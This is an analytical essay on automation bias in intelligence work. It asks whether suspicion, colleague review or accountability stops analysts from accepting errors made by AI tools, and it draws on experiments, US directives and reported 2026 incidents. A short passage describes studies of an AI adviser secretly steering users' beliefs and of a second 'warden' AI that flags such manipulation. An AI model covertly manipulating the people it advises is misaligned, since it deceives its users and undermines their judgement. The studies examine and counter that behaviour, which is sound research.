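There is little experimental evidence for this effect. In a study of more than 200 people, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right ones, and that runs of honest answers restored trust after participants had detected misleading ones. But their trust in each answer depended mainly on its explanation, and little on earlier tasks. If analysts are similar, a convincing planted error may deceive them even without a long run of correct outputs beforehand.

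### Whether training to expect deception helps

Unlike the participants in most of these experiments, analysts expect opponents to deceive them. In the 1970s, the CIA's imagery centre studied Soviet camouflage, concealment and deception, and its research office hired consultants to study methods of deception, according to an article in a CIA journal. An analyst with this background might be suspicious of a machine's output from the start, especially at a site where she expects an opponent to hide something. This is the best argument for the training view when an opponent is involved.

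Suspicion might make an analyst better at telling true marks from false ones (a higher d′), or it might only shift her criterion, making her more likely to reject both.

Rejecting more marks can be worthwhile even if the analyst gets no better at telling true marks from false ones. Suppose that software places 1,000 marks, of which 50 are false, and that she rejects 40 per cent of the false marks and 8 per cent of the true ones (these numbers are also invented). If she becomes suspicious enough to reject 60 per cent of the false marks, with no change in d′, she will also reject about 18 per cent of the true ones. She then catches 10 more false marks but loses about 99 more true ones. If deception has made 300 of the marks false, the same change catches 60 more false marks and loses about 73 more true ones, which may well be worthwhile. But this assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot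 as ordinary ones, and an opponent will try to make them harder to spot.

No published experiment appears to have tested working intelligence analysts with a decision aid whose errors an opponent had chosen. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) comes closest. In that study, 32 Air Force officers supervised a simulated unmanned ground vehicle through eight missions, some of which included cyber-attacks. A warning system called a sentinel was supposed to alert them, but it sometimes missed attacks or raised false alarms.

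When the sentinel missed an attack, the officers still became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Gay and colleagues classed 21.9 per cent of the responses in these missions as over-reliance and another 17.2 per cent as less desirable for other reasons. When the sentinel raised a false alarm, 95.3 per cent of the responses were highly desirable. The officers handled false alerts much better than missing ones. These percentages match 14, 11 and 61 responses out of 64, a small enough sample that the true rates could be quite different.

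Officers who were more suspicious also responded more slowly and made worse decisions. Suspicion may not have been the cause, because an attack without an alert would both arouse suspicion and make the right decision harder. But the finding does not support the idea that suspicion is enough to protect people.

Analysts might also fail to suspect the software. *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* sets out the theory behind this research, in which a critical component of suspicion is the belief that someone has malicious intent. An analyst may readily attribute malice to a foreign government or a human source but assume that her software's errors are only accidental. Gay and colleagues write that military operators normally learn to trust their systems. Training in deception would help more if it taught analysts that an opponent can act through the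 software.

Even people who rightly suspect deception may reject the wrong evidence. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argues that deception usually works by reinforcing what its target already believes. An analyst who suspects deception will tend to dismiss the evidence that contradicts her expectations, which may be the genuine evidence. For example, if the software labels a decoy as a launcher where she expected to find one, she may decide that a report contradicting the label is the deception.

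Heuer supports this with a historical study by Barton Whaley of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. In ten of them, one side obtained what appeared to be the other's detailed plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets of plans that were fake and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fakes. In 1977, Israeli military intelligence also mistook a genuine offer for deception when it judged that President Sadat's proposal to visit Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack.

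If people had rejected four of the ten plans at random, the chance that all four were genuine would have been only about 2 per cent. But Whaley studied cases of surprise and deception, which are more likely to be recorded when someone has been fooled, so attempts that analysts saw through straight away may be missing. The cases are good evidence that suspicion can go badly wrong, but not that it usually does.

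Heuer also discussed laboratory findings about judgement with experienced analysts on training courses, and they broadly agreed that the same mental processes affected their work. He repeated several of the experiments with groups of analysts and got similar results, though he describes these repeats as small, informal classroom demonstrations. The experiments tested how people handle evidence in general, not how they use machines.

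Intelligence agencies teach structured techniques meant to counter such errors. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations and judges each piece of evidence against all of them. In principle, this should help her ask what she would expect to see if the launchers were decoys. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, write that there is little evidence on how analysts apply structured techniques or whether the techniques work.

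There is even less evidence on whether this technique helps against deception. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had recently trained in the technique with untrained analysts from the same cohort, which is a much better comparison than one between cadets and the public. But *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) points out that earlier tests of the technique used numerical evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate. Such tests cannot show whether the technique helps people notice that some of the evidence is false. Karvetski and Mandel therefore varied the reliability of the sources and the credibility of the information. This is closer to an analyst's problem, but their study still did not include a machine that an opponent could deceive.

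Experiments with the public suggest that general warnings do little to improve discrimination. *Diverse Misinformation* reports that people who were not looking for deepfakes were 51 per cent accurate, compared with 66 per cent for participants in Groh and colleagues' experiment, who knew that half of the videos were fake. The two groups watched different videos in different studies, so the gap may not be due to suspicion. Within Groh and colleagues' experiment, participants' criterion shifted as they went on, making them more willing to call any video fake, but their discrimination did not improve. By the last video, they were about 18 per cent better at identifying fakes and 18 per cent worse at identifying real videos, with no gain in overall accuracy.

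Other attempts to prepare people had similarly weak effects. Listeners in *Warning* who heard examples of fake speech beforehand scored 75.5 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for those who did not. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that a warning label on a video does not enable people to spot the irregularities by looking more closely.

Feedback has had better results. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge the same set of videos twice, in a procedure that included corrective feedback. On one of the two sets, accuracy rose from 59.5 to 68.2 per cent. Participants missed fewer fakes without raising more false alarms, so they had become better at telling fake videos from real ones. However, some may simply have remembered the answers, and analysts rarely get such feedback on real deceptions.

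Specific warnings about an adviser also seem to help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which 488 people talked to an AI adviser that was secretly trying to steer them. Those who saw disclosures of its incentives and tactics shifted their beliefs towards its aim 78 per cent less than those who did not. That result covers only a manipulative adviser, so the same disclosures might also have put people off honest advice.

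*LLM Wardens* (2026) reports an experiment with 120 people in which a second AI system, the warden, followed the user's conversation with an AI adviser and warned the user when it detected manipulation. The warden reduced a manipulative adviser's success rate by 19 to 45 percentage points across four scenarios, although the smallest reduction was not statistically significant. It also reduced an honest adviser's success rate by an average of 8.6 points, partly because it mistook an ordinary discussion of job candidates for manipulation.

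Users with a warden were therefore better at rejecting bad advice without rejecting nearly as much good advice. Suspicion would have to do the same to be useful to an analyst. But the warden did much of the judging for these users. An agency that adopted one would still need its analysts to decide when to believe the warnings, and its opponents could try to deceive the warden too.

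## Whether review by colleagues catches errors taken from the machine

Colleagues and supervisors normally read an analyst's draft before it reaches a commander or policymaker, so they can catch a machine's error that she has accepted. In the earlier formula for errors in reports (m × a × r), r is the share of accepted errors that these reviewers miss. There appears to be no published estimate of r for any intelligence agency. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the rules on what a draft must contain, experiments in which two people worked with one machine, and a few reported failures.

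### What a reviewer sees

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the main American standards in two directives. *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, covers the quality of analysis. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, covers how a report identifies its sources. Neither specifies who must read a draft before release, or in what order. Directive 206 defines a disseminated product as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated", but each agency decides what that involves.

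Under Directive 206, an analyst must add a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. The note identifies the source's producer, title and date, with enough detail for a reader to find it. The analyst also describes the source's quality, including possible deception. A reviewer therefore has the draft and its endnotes, and can read the sources if he has time and access.

Reviewers can catch some machine errors by checking the cited sources. Suppose a language model summarizes a report from a human source and drops the word "unconfirmed". A reviewer who follows the endnote to the original report can find the missing word in a minute.

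A false mark on a satellite picture is harder to catch. Directive 206 calls for the most original source "in a form appropriate for use in analysis". For an all-source report on missile launchers, that source may well be an image analyst's report rather than the picture. If the image analyst accepted a false mark, the cited report will agree with the draft. To find the error, the reviewer would have to check the radar picture behind the report, which he may not know how to read.

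Omission errors are even harder for reviewers to catch, because no endnote refers to a message the analyst never read. Under Directive 206, analysts should also avoid exhaustive lists of sources and may not add references just to show how widely they searched. These rules keep reports readable, but they also mean a reviewer usually can't tell from the draft what the analyst looked at and what the software left out.

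Directive 203 can help reviewers find omissions because it requires analysts to explain how their major judgements differ from those in earlier reports. If last month's report placed a submarine at the far pier and the new draft doesn't mention it, the reviewer can ask what happened to it. Analysts should also identify important gaps in their information, acknowledge contrary evidence and assess plausible alternatives. But these requirements help reveal an omission only if the reviewer has an earlier report to compare or knows enough to expect the missing information.

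A reviewer may also not know that a machine was involved. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their "sources, data, and methodologies", and to distinguish underlying information from judgements. Software output is hard to place in either category. A mark on a picture is the software's classification, but an analyst could easily report it as something the picture shows. Neither directive mentions AI. ODNI has since issued a standard on citing public and commercial information that also covers services powered by AI, according to Federal News Network. Even so, CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, according to remarks by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, in The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*.

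Urgent reports get less scrutiny of this kind. In a crisis, an agency may release a report without full sourcing if it reissues the report with the sources within 30 days. A commander who has to act before the reissue will read the version without full sourcing.

ODNI and the agencies also evaluate reports against the standards in Directive 203. These evaluations help improve training but do little to catch a particular machine error. Only one of the nine detailed standards directly concerns the accuracy of judgements, so a clearly argued, well-sourced report that rests on a false mark could meet most of the others.

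### How much a second check adds

Suppose that an analyst catches 60 per cent of the machine's errors and that a reviewer, working alone, would also catch 60 per cent (these numbers are invented). The share that gets past both depends on how many of the errors the analyst missed are caught by the reviewer. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of those too, 16 per cent of all the errors get through (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). If the reviewer catches only 20 per cent of them, 32 per cent get through (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32).

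| Out of 100 machine errors | Independent checks | Overlapping checks |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst catches | 60 | 60 |
| Reviewer catches, of the 40 she missed | 24 | 8 |
| Errors that get through | 16 | 32 |
| Reviewer would catch working alone | 60 | 60 |

The last row is the same in both columns. When the checks overlap, the reviewer working alone would catch 52 of the 60 errors the analyst catches and 8 of the 40 she misses. An agency that tested its analysts and reviewers separately would find that each caught 60 per cent of errors, but could not tell whether 16 or 32 per cent were reaching its readers.

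If both people miss the same share p of the errors, the share that gets past both of them is

p² + φp(1 − p)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the checks are independent and 1 when the reviewer misses exactly the errors that the analyst missed. With p at 0.4, the overlapping checks in the table have a φ of about 0.67. If φ were 1, 40 per cent would get through and the review would add nothing.

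Adding reviewers is an inefficient remedy. If each catches 20 per cent of the errors that reach them, it takes four successive reviewers to bring the figure down to about 16 per cent, which one independent reviewer could achieve. Four is probably too few, because errors that several reviewers have missed are likely to be the hardest to spot.

Some overlap between the reviewer's errors and the machine's is unavoidable, because a blurred picture is hard for everyone. In Berger and colleagues' data, a second person did worse on the items the machine got wrong, even without having seen its answer. But an agency's procedures can add to the overlap. A reviewer who reads the analyst's conclusion first may look for evidence that supports it, and one who checks the draft with the same chatbot may get the same wrong answer. Asking reviewers to examine the picture without the software's boxes before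 they read the draft should make their check more independent, though it would also take longer.

### Two people at one display

Skitka's NASA report includes an experiment on whether a partner reduces automation bias. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same simulator and monitoring aid as in the 1999 experiment, but flew four flights instead of eight. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, and worked through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six false directions.

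On average, the crews and solo students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 per cent) and followed 3.25 of the six false directions (54 per cent). Having a partner made no statistically significant difference to either figure. In a 2000 journal article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make either kind of error.

The data fit that conclusion but do not rule out a modest benefit. The experiment compared 48 crews with 48 people working alone, and Skitka reports that errors varied widely, so it could easily have missed a reduction of half an error in six.

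The experiment is strong evidence against independent checking. If crew members had checked independently, so that a crew missed an event only when both members missed it, the overall average of 31 per cent would imply that solo students missed about 43 per cent of the unannounced events and crews about 19 per cent. The experiment would very probably have detected a gap that wide. For false directions, the same calculation gives 65 per cent for solo students and 43 per cent for crews, a gap the experiment should also have detected.

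The second person may have added so little for several reasons. The multiplication problems took some of the co-pilot's attention. He also had no buttons, so if he noticed a drifting gauge but spoke too late, the crew still missed it. Or each student may have left the checking to the other. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. Analysts and reviewers could do the same, with the analyst expecting the reviewer to catch any mistakes and the reviewer assuming the analyst has already checked.

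The result is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka adds that a parallel simulator study with professional pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center also found automation bias in two-person crews. That study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it is evidence that trained crews make these errors, but not that they make them as often as individuals.

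### What training changed in the crews

Skitka also varied the instructions students received before they flew. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directions and another that they must. They told the third group that they must check, and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Instructions | False directions followed, out of six | Rate |
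|---|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Must check, and learned about both kinds of error | 2.59 | 43% |

The third group followed significantly fewer false directions than the other two. The first two groups did not differ significantly, and adding the word "Verify" to every direction on the screen had no detectable effect. An agency should therefore not expect much from a banner that reminds analysts to check AI output. Explaining the errors worked better, though students who had just heard the explanation still followed more than 40% of the false directions.

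None of the instructions significantly reduced omission errors, probably because nothing on the screen shows a person that the machine has missed an event. She can catch it only by watching everything constantly. A false direction does appear on the screen, so a person who has learned to be wary knows when to check and what to look at. Reviewers have a similar problem with omissions. Training might well teach them to question the statements in a draft, but it would have to do more to make them look for what the analyst left out.

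### How a later reviewer differs from a co-pilot

A reviewer has several advantages over the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment. A drifting gauge returned to normal after about ten seconds, whereas a reviewer may have hours. He can send a draft back, while the co-pilot could only speak up. His task is to look for faults, and he may know the subject better than the analyst does. He also played no part in accepting the software's answer, so he may find it easier to doubt. (The prospect of his review might make the analyst more careful beforehand, but that is a separate effect.)

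The co-pilot's main advantage was access to the evidence. He could see the gauges and the map, which were always right, and he could see which messages came from the aid. A reviewer starts with the analyst's prose, where the software's contribution may be indistinguishable from the analyst's own, and has to follow an endnote to reach anything else.

Reviewers should therefore do better than co-pilots at catching false statements they can trace to a source, but may do no better, and possibly worse, at catching omissions. This is an inference from the two settings, since neither simulator experiment in Skitka's report included a later reviewer.

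The reviewer's advantage in time could also shrink. According to The Cipher Brief, an analyst may now get a machine's results in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source checks and approval. Managers will want to shorten that wait. Even if they don't, a tool that lets analysts write three times as many drafts leaves the same reviewers a third of the time for each. The Cipher Brief also reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, which gives reviewers little chance to catch errors.

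### The report on a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a machine's error had got as far as a military operation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

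Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells a CNN story, reports that an analyst at US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation.

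Officials caught the error when they examined the intelligence itself more closely, but by then the report had circulated and forces had begun to act on it. It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the report before its release. Either way, planners, commanders and aircrew could all have acted on it without adding an independent check, because each of them was relying on the same answer from the chatbot.

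The second use of AI may have made the error harder to notice. People who receive a report in the standard format have some reason to assume that it went through the standard process, but a chatbot can now produce that format for a report that did not. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that officials found that AI had helped to produce the report only when they examined the intelligence more closely. If the report did not disclose the use of AI, its first readers had no particular reason to suspect the kind of mistake that chatbots make.

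Several of CNN's sources also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials thought the technology was putting pressure on analysts to work faster. Both claims are plausible, but they are impressions, and nobody appears to have measured either.

The whole account rests on unnamed sources, four of them according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. The many other outlets that covered the case were repeating CNN, so they add little corroboration.

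The ship case is good evidence that an accepted machine error can reach the people who act on it, but even if every detail is right, one case can't show how often this happens. Estimating r would require the number of machine errors that analysts accepted and the number of those that reviewers then caught. News coverage is a poor guide to both because it misses errors that supervisors quietly correct and errors that nobody notices.

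### The strike on the school in Minab

Human review can also fail when the error did not come from a machine. During the same war, a US missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Critics soon blamed AI, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary asking how extensively the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran.

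Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a different explanation, based on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on an American target list for some time. Analysts either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. They also failed to recognise changes in satellite pictures, including new walls and a separate entrance.

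The target should have gone through several checks. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information, and no older picture to compare with the current one, would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. If this account is right, the checks were far from independent, because everyone relied on the same outdated record. The reviewers could have asked for software to compare the pictures, but it is unclear whether they did.

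The account is not conclusive, because much of it describes how the military usually selects and reviews such targets rather than what particular people did with this one. Albergotti's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake is also untested. Software that compared old and new pictures might have caught the mistake, but software that summarised the existing target record could have repeated it.

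Minab still matters for judging cases like the Chinese ship. The first flight-simulator experiment had an unaided group for comparison, but intelligence review has no such baseline. Unless an agency knows how often reviewers miss errors that analysts made on their own, it cannot tell whether errors taken from a machine are harder to catch.

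## Whether accountability and career consequences make people more careful

An analyst knows before she starts a report that a supervisor will read it, and that investigators may review it years later if she is badly wrong. The students in the flight simulator had nothing comparable to fear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But it isn't clear whether accountability reduces the bias or increases it. An analyst who fears blame may check the software more carefully, or she may agree with it because that seems safest.

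### Three kinds of stakes

People use "high stakes" to mean at least three things. A decision can harm others, as when soldiers come within range of a launcher that the analyst missed. It can affect the analyst's pay, if she earns a bonus for accuracy. Or she may have to answer for it to someone who can promote or dismiss her. Only the last is accountability, which *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) defines as pressure to justify a judgement to an evaluator. The definition comes from a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock.

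The risk of harming someone, a reward for accuracy, and having to justify a decision may not have the same effect. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed many cancers in the clinic, where a miss could have led to a patient's death, so the risk of harming someone does not guarantee that people will find what they are looking for. In Beck and colleagues' study, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was tiny. Neither study was designed to vary whether people had to justify their decisions, so neither provides much evidence about accountability.

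Accountability is also sometimes defined in a way that nearly guarantees it makes people more careful. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) quotes Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's description of accountability as pressure to take in more information and combine it in more complicated ways. By that definition, an analyst who responded to the fear of dismissal by copying the software's output would not count as accountable. Lerner and Tetlock's definition doesn't specify how she responds to the pressure.

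### Experiments with students and airline pilots

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer automation-bias errors than students accountable for neither. Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors.

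Accountability worked better than the instructions given in the experiment with two-person crews. None of those instructions significantly reduced omission errors. This may be because having to answer for the result gives people a reason to watch everything, including gauges for which the aid gives no alert.

The accountability was still very mild by an analyst's standards. In the earlier research that Wilkins reviewed, the researcher acted as an authority figure and was present during the experiment, so the students expected to face someone in the same building about something that had just happened. Even this mild accountability helped, which is encouraging, but the students had almost none to begin with. Analysts already have plenty, so an agency would want to know whether adding more helps.

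An experiment with professional airline pilots, published by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1998, is closer to that situation. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier summary of the research on students and pilots, reports the same association in both groups.

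The pilots' feeling of accountability is only a correlation, because the researchers did not decide who would have it. There are at least three other ways to explain the association:

- Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments. Making a careless pilot feel accountable would then not necessarily change what he does.
- A pilot who has checked everything and flown well may be readier to say that he felt accountable for his flying, in which case the checking produced the answer to the question.
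- Mosier and colleagues looked for the association after the planned comparison had shown nothing. Researchers who look through enough attitudes will usually find one that goes with good performance by chance.

The last explanation is less likely if the association also appeared among the students, as the 1996 summary reports. The other two could apply to both groups.

Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instructions add nothing, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If the first explanation is right, the same is probably true of analysts, and a new warning that they will be held responsible for AI errors would achieve little. Existing accountability would also not be enough to prevent automation bias, since these pilots still made such errors.

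### Why an analyst might check more, or agree more

The argument that fear of blame makes people check rests mainly on Tetlock's experiments from the 1980s, which involved no machines. As Wilkins summarises them, people who expected to have to justify their views thought more thoroughly and self-critically, and gave less weight to the information they received first. This last effect could matter a lot for an analyst whose software marks a picture before she looks at it.

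Lerner and Tetlock's review found that accountability usually helped most when people knew before they decided that they would be accountable, and didn't know what their audience thought. Analysts meet the first condition but often not the second. For example, an analyst whose director has championed a detection system for two years knows what the director would like to hear about it. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to face someone with a different position either thought in more complex ways or shifted their views.

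Accountability could instead make people more likely to agree with the machine. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a theoretical paper, argues that bad outcomes lead to audits, and that a decision that went badly looks worse if the decision-maker rejected a recommendation. A doctor sued for malpractice, for example, has to show that he followed accepted practice, and departing from an algorithm's standard advice may attract extra scrutiny. Likewise, if an analyst overrode software that turned out to be right, the record would show that she had rejected the correct answer.

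Mary Cummings makes a related argument about military systems in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. She is concerned that decision aids may weaken users' sense of moral responsibility for what happens. The first flight-simulator study gives this some support, since it linked off-loading responsibility to errors.

Doctors seem to worry about blame both when they follow an AI's advice and when they go against it. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one doctor expected that a psychiatrist who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died. But participants were also wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's recommendation. If analysts feel the same way, fear of blame will not consistently make them more or less likely to follow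 an AI's advice.

### How observers judge people who follow or override a machine

Whether following the machine is safer depends on how other people assign blame, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which people could shift blame for bad outcomes more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person. But the paper also reports that observers frequently judge professionals who use such systems more harshly, especially after mistakes. Other research on human responsibility suggests that managers may blame users for bad outcomes even when trusting the system was the right decision.

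Two experiments on medical malpractice directly compare following an AI's advice with overriding it. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults in March 2020 to judge a fictional doctor who was treating a woman for ovarian cancer. An AI system in routine use at the hospital recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

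In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples of American and German adults and with 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts.

Both teams mainly compare accepting a given recommendation with rejecting it. That comparison mixes two things, because a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also gives an unusual one. Rearranging their averages by the dose the patient received separates the two:

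| People judging | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed | Average advantage of following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.2 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.4 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.5 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.2 |

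(Tacconelli and colleagues print one of the German doctors' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

In every row, observers thought better of the doctor who followed the AI than of one who gave the same dose against its advice, but the difference was large only in 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the four averages do fall in the same order, but the advantage of following the AI was about a third of its 2020 size. Attitudes to AI may have changed in three years, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

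The German doctors are the most relevant group, because the people who judge an analyst are also usually professionals. Their ratings depended reliably on whether the doctor had followed the AI (p = 0.01) but not on whether the dose was standard (p = 0.23). Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German doctors took both into account. The results fit at least as well if they considered only whether their colleague had followed the AI, and a sample of 248 is too small to distinguish the two explanations.

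The experiments may exaggerate how much observers dislike overriding itself. When a patient comes to harm after a doctor has rejected the AI's advice, readers can infer that the AI was right, whereas harm after accepting the advice means that both the doctor and the AI were wrong. Investigators looking into an intelligence failure would have the same hindsight, so this is less of a problem here than it would be in a study of fairness. A bigger limitation is that no participants judged a doctor who overrode the AI and was right. The ratings were also fairly lenient, with only one of the sixteen averages below the midpoint of the scale. Finally, an analyst's supervisor is in a different position from a juror, because he may have chosen the software himself or have reason to protect his staff.

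### Which errors come to light

Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm in the first place. An analyst's risk depends on something further, which is whether anyone ever discovers the error. For a given decision,

risk of blame = w × e × b

where w is the chance that the decision is wrong, e is the chance that a wrong decision comes to light, and b is the chance that people blame her once it has.

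The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose she has examined a picture and thinks it 60 per cent likely that the software is wrong. If she follows it, w is 0.6, and if she overrides it, w is 0.4. If an error is exposed, her superiors would blame her 30 per cent of the time if she had followed the software and 70 per cent of the time if she had overridden it. A missed launcher is exposed 80 per cent of the time, because the launcher eventually fires or appears in a parade, but a false report of a launcher is exposed only 10 per cent of the time.

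| | Software marks a launcher that she doubts | Software is silent about a launcher that she thinks she sees |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.8% | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 14.4% |
| She overrides it | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 22.4% | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 2.8% |

Her career is safer if she reports a launcher in both cases, which means following the software when it flags one and overriding it when it does not. Fear of blame lowers her response criterion (c) without making her better at recognising launchers. She would make fewer omission errors and more commission errors, so an experiment that counted only one kind would misrepresent the effect of accountability.

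*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* gives an example of errors that stay hidden. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. A judge who cares about his reputation therefore has a reason to jail people in doubtful cases, whatever the algorithm recommends.

The pattern would reverse wherever false reports are the errors that are discovered, as with the report about the Chinese ship. An analyst who expects forces to act on her report at once has a strong reason to doubt a false mark, at least if she thinks someone will look again before it is too late.

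### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Tetlock distinguishes accountability for how a decision is made from accountability for its outcome. Under outcome accountability, a supervisor asks whether there was a launcher in the clearing. Under process accountability, the supervisor asks whether the analyst examined the picture, looked for other sources and considered whether the object might be a decoy. The distinction is especially relevant to automation bias because a supervisor who looks only at outcomes will not notice that an analyst skipped a check when the machine was right.

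The supervisor would also need to know the outcomes of thousands of judgements. Suppose that software is right about 98 per cent of pictures. An analyst who accepts everything unchecked is wrong about 2 per cent. Her colleague checks every picture, catches half of the software's errors and introduces none of her own, so she is wrong about 1 per cent. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at a 5 per cent significance level, the supervisor would need about 2,300 pictures with known answers from each analyst. With fewer pictures, the analyst who doesn't check will often look just as good, and she will finish sooner.

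Process accountability avoids this problem, but it requires an accurate account of what the analyst did, and she may misremember it. In the airline experiment, pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An analyst could similarly sincerely report comparing two pictures when she had looked at only one. A log of the files she opened would be more reliable, but it would not show whether she noticed what was in them. Medical students often missed dangerous drugs even after opening the right page.

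An agency may also count using the software as good process. If the written procedure starts from the software's marks, overriding them is an exception to the procedure. Process accountability would then encourage the over-reliance it should prevent. This is the organisation view's strongest point about careers, because the same fear of blame could produce more checking in one agency and less in another.

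Sluga's *Hour of Judgment*, a study of decision-making under accountability, examines whether process accountability leads to more accurate judgement, which is partly an empirical question. The student experiment slightly complicates the case for process accountability, because accountability for accuracy, which is closer to outcome accountability, also reduced automation bias. But the students' answers could be judged right or wrong at once and the gauges were always correct, so checking the gauges was nearly the same as being right.

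### Evidence from accounting

Accountants are a useful comparison for intelligence analysts because reviewers and regulators examine their work and they increasingly use algorithmic estimates. But in the experiment that most directly varied the pressure to justify a decision, Aghazadeh and colleagues recruited members of the general public rather than accountants. Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value, either to decide whether to sell it or to report the value on a business loan application, where they could expect someone else to examine the figure.

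Participants gave a first estimate, received a second from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice. For example, someone who starts at $300,000, hears $340,000 and settles on $320,000 has moved halfway.

When participants received no information about accuracy, those reporting a value relied on the algorithm more than those deciding whether to sell. In a follow-up experiment on reporting, people whose goal was to be objective favoured the algorithm over the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate. Aghazadeh and colleagues conclude that people value algorithms when they want to appear objective. This fits the prediction that accountability makes people rely on the algorithm, and it suggests a motive other than fear of having overridden it.

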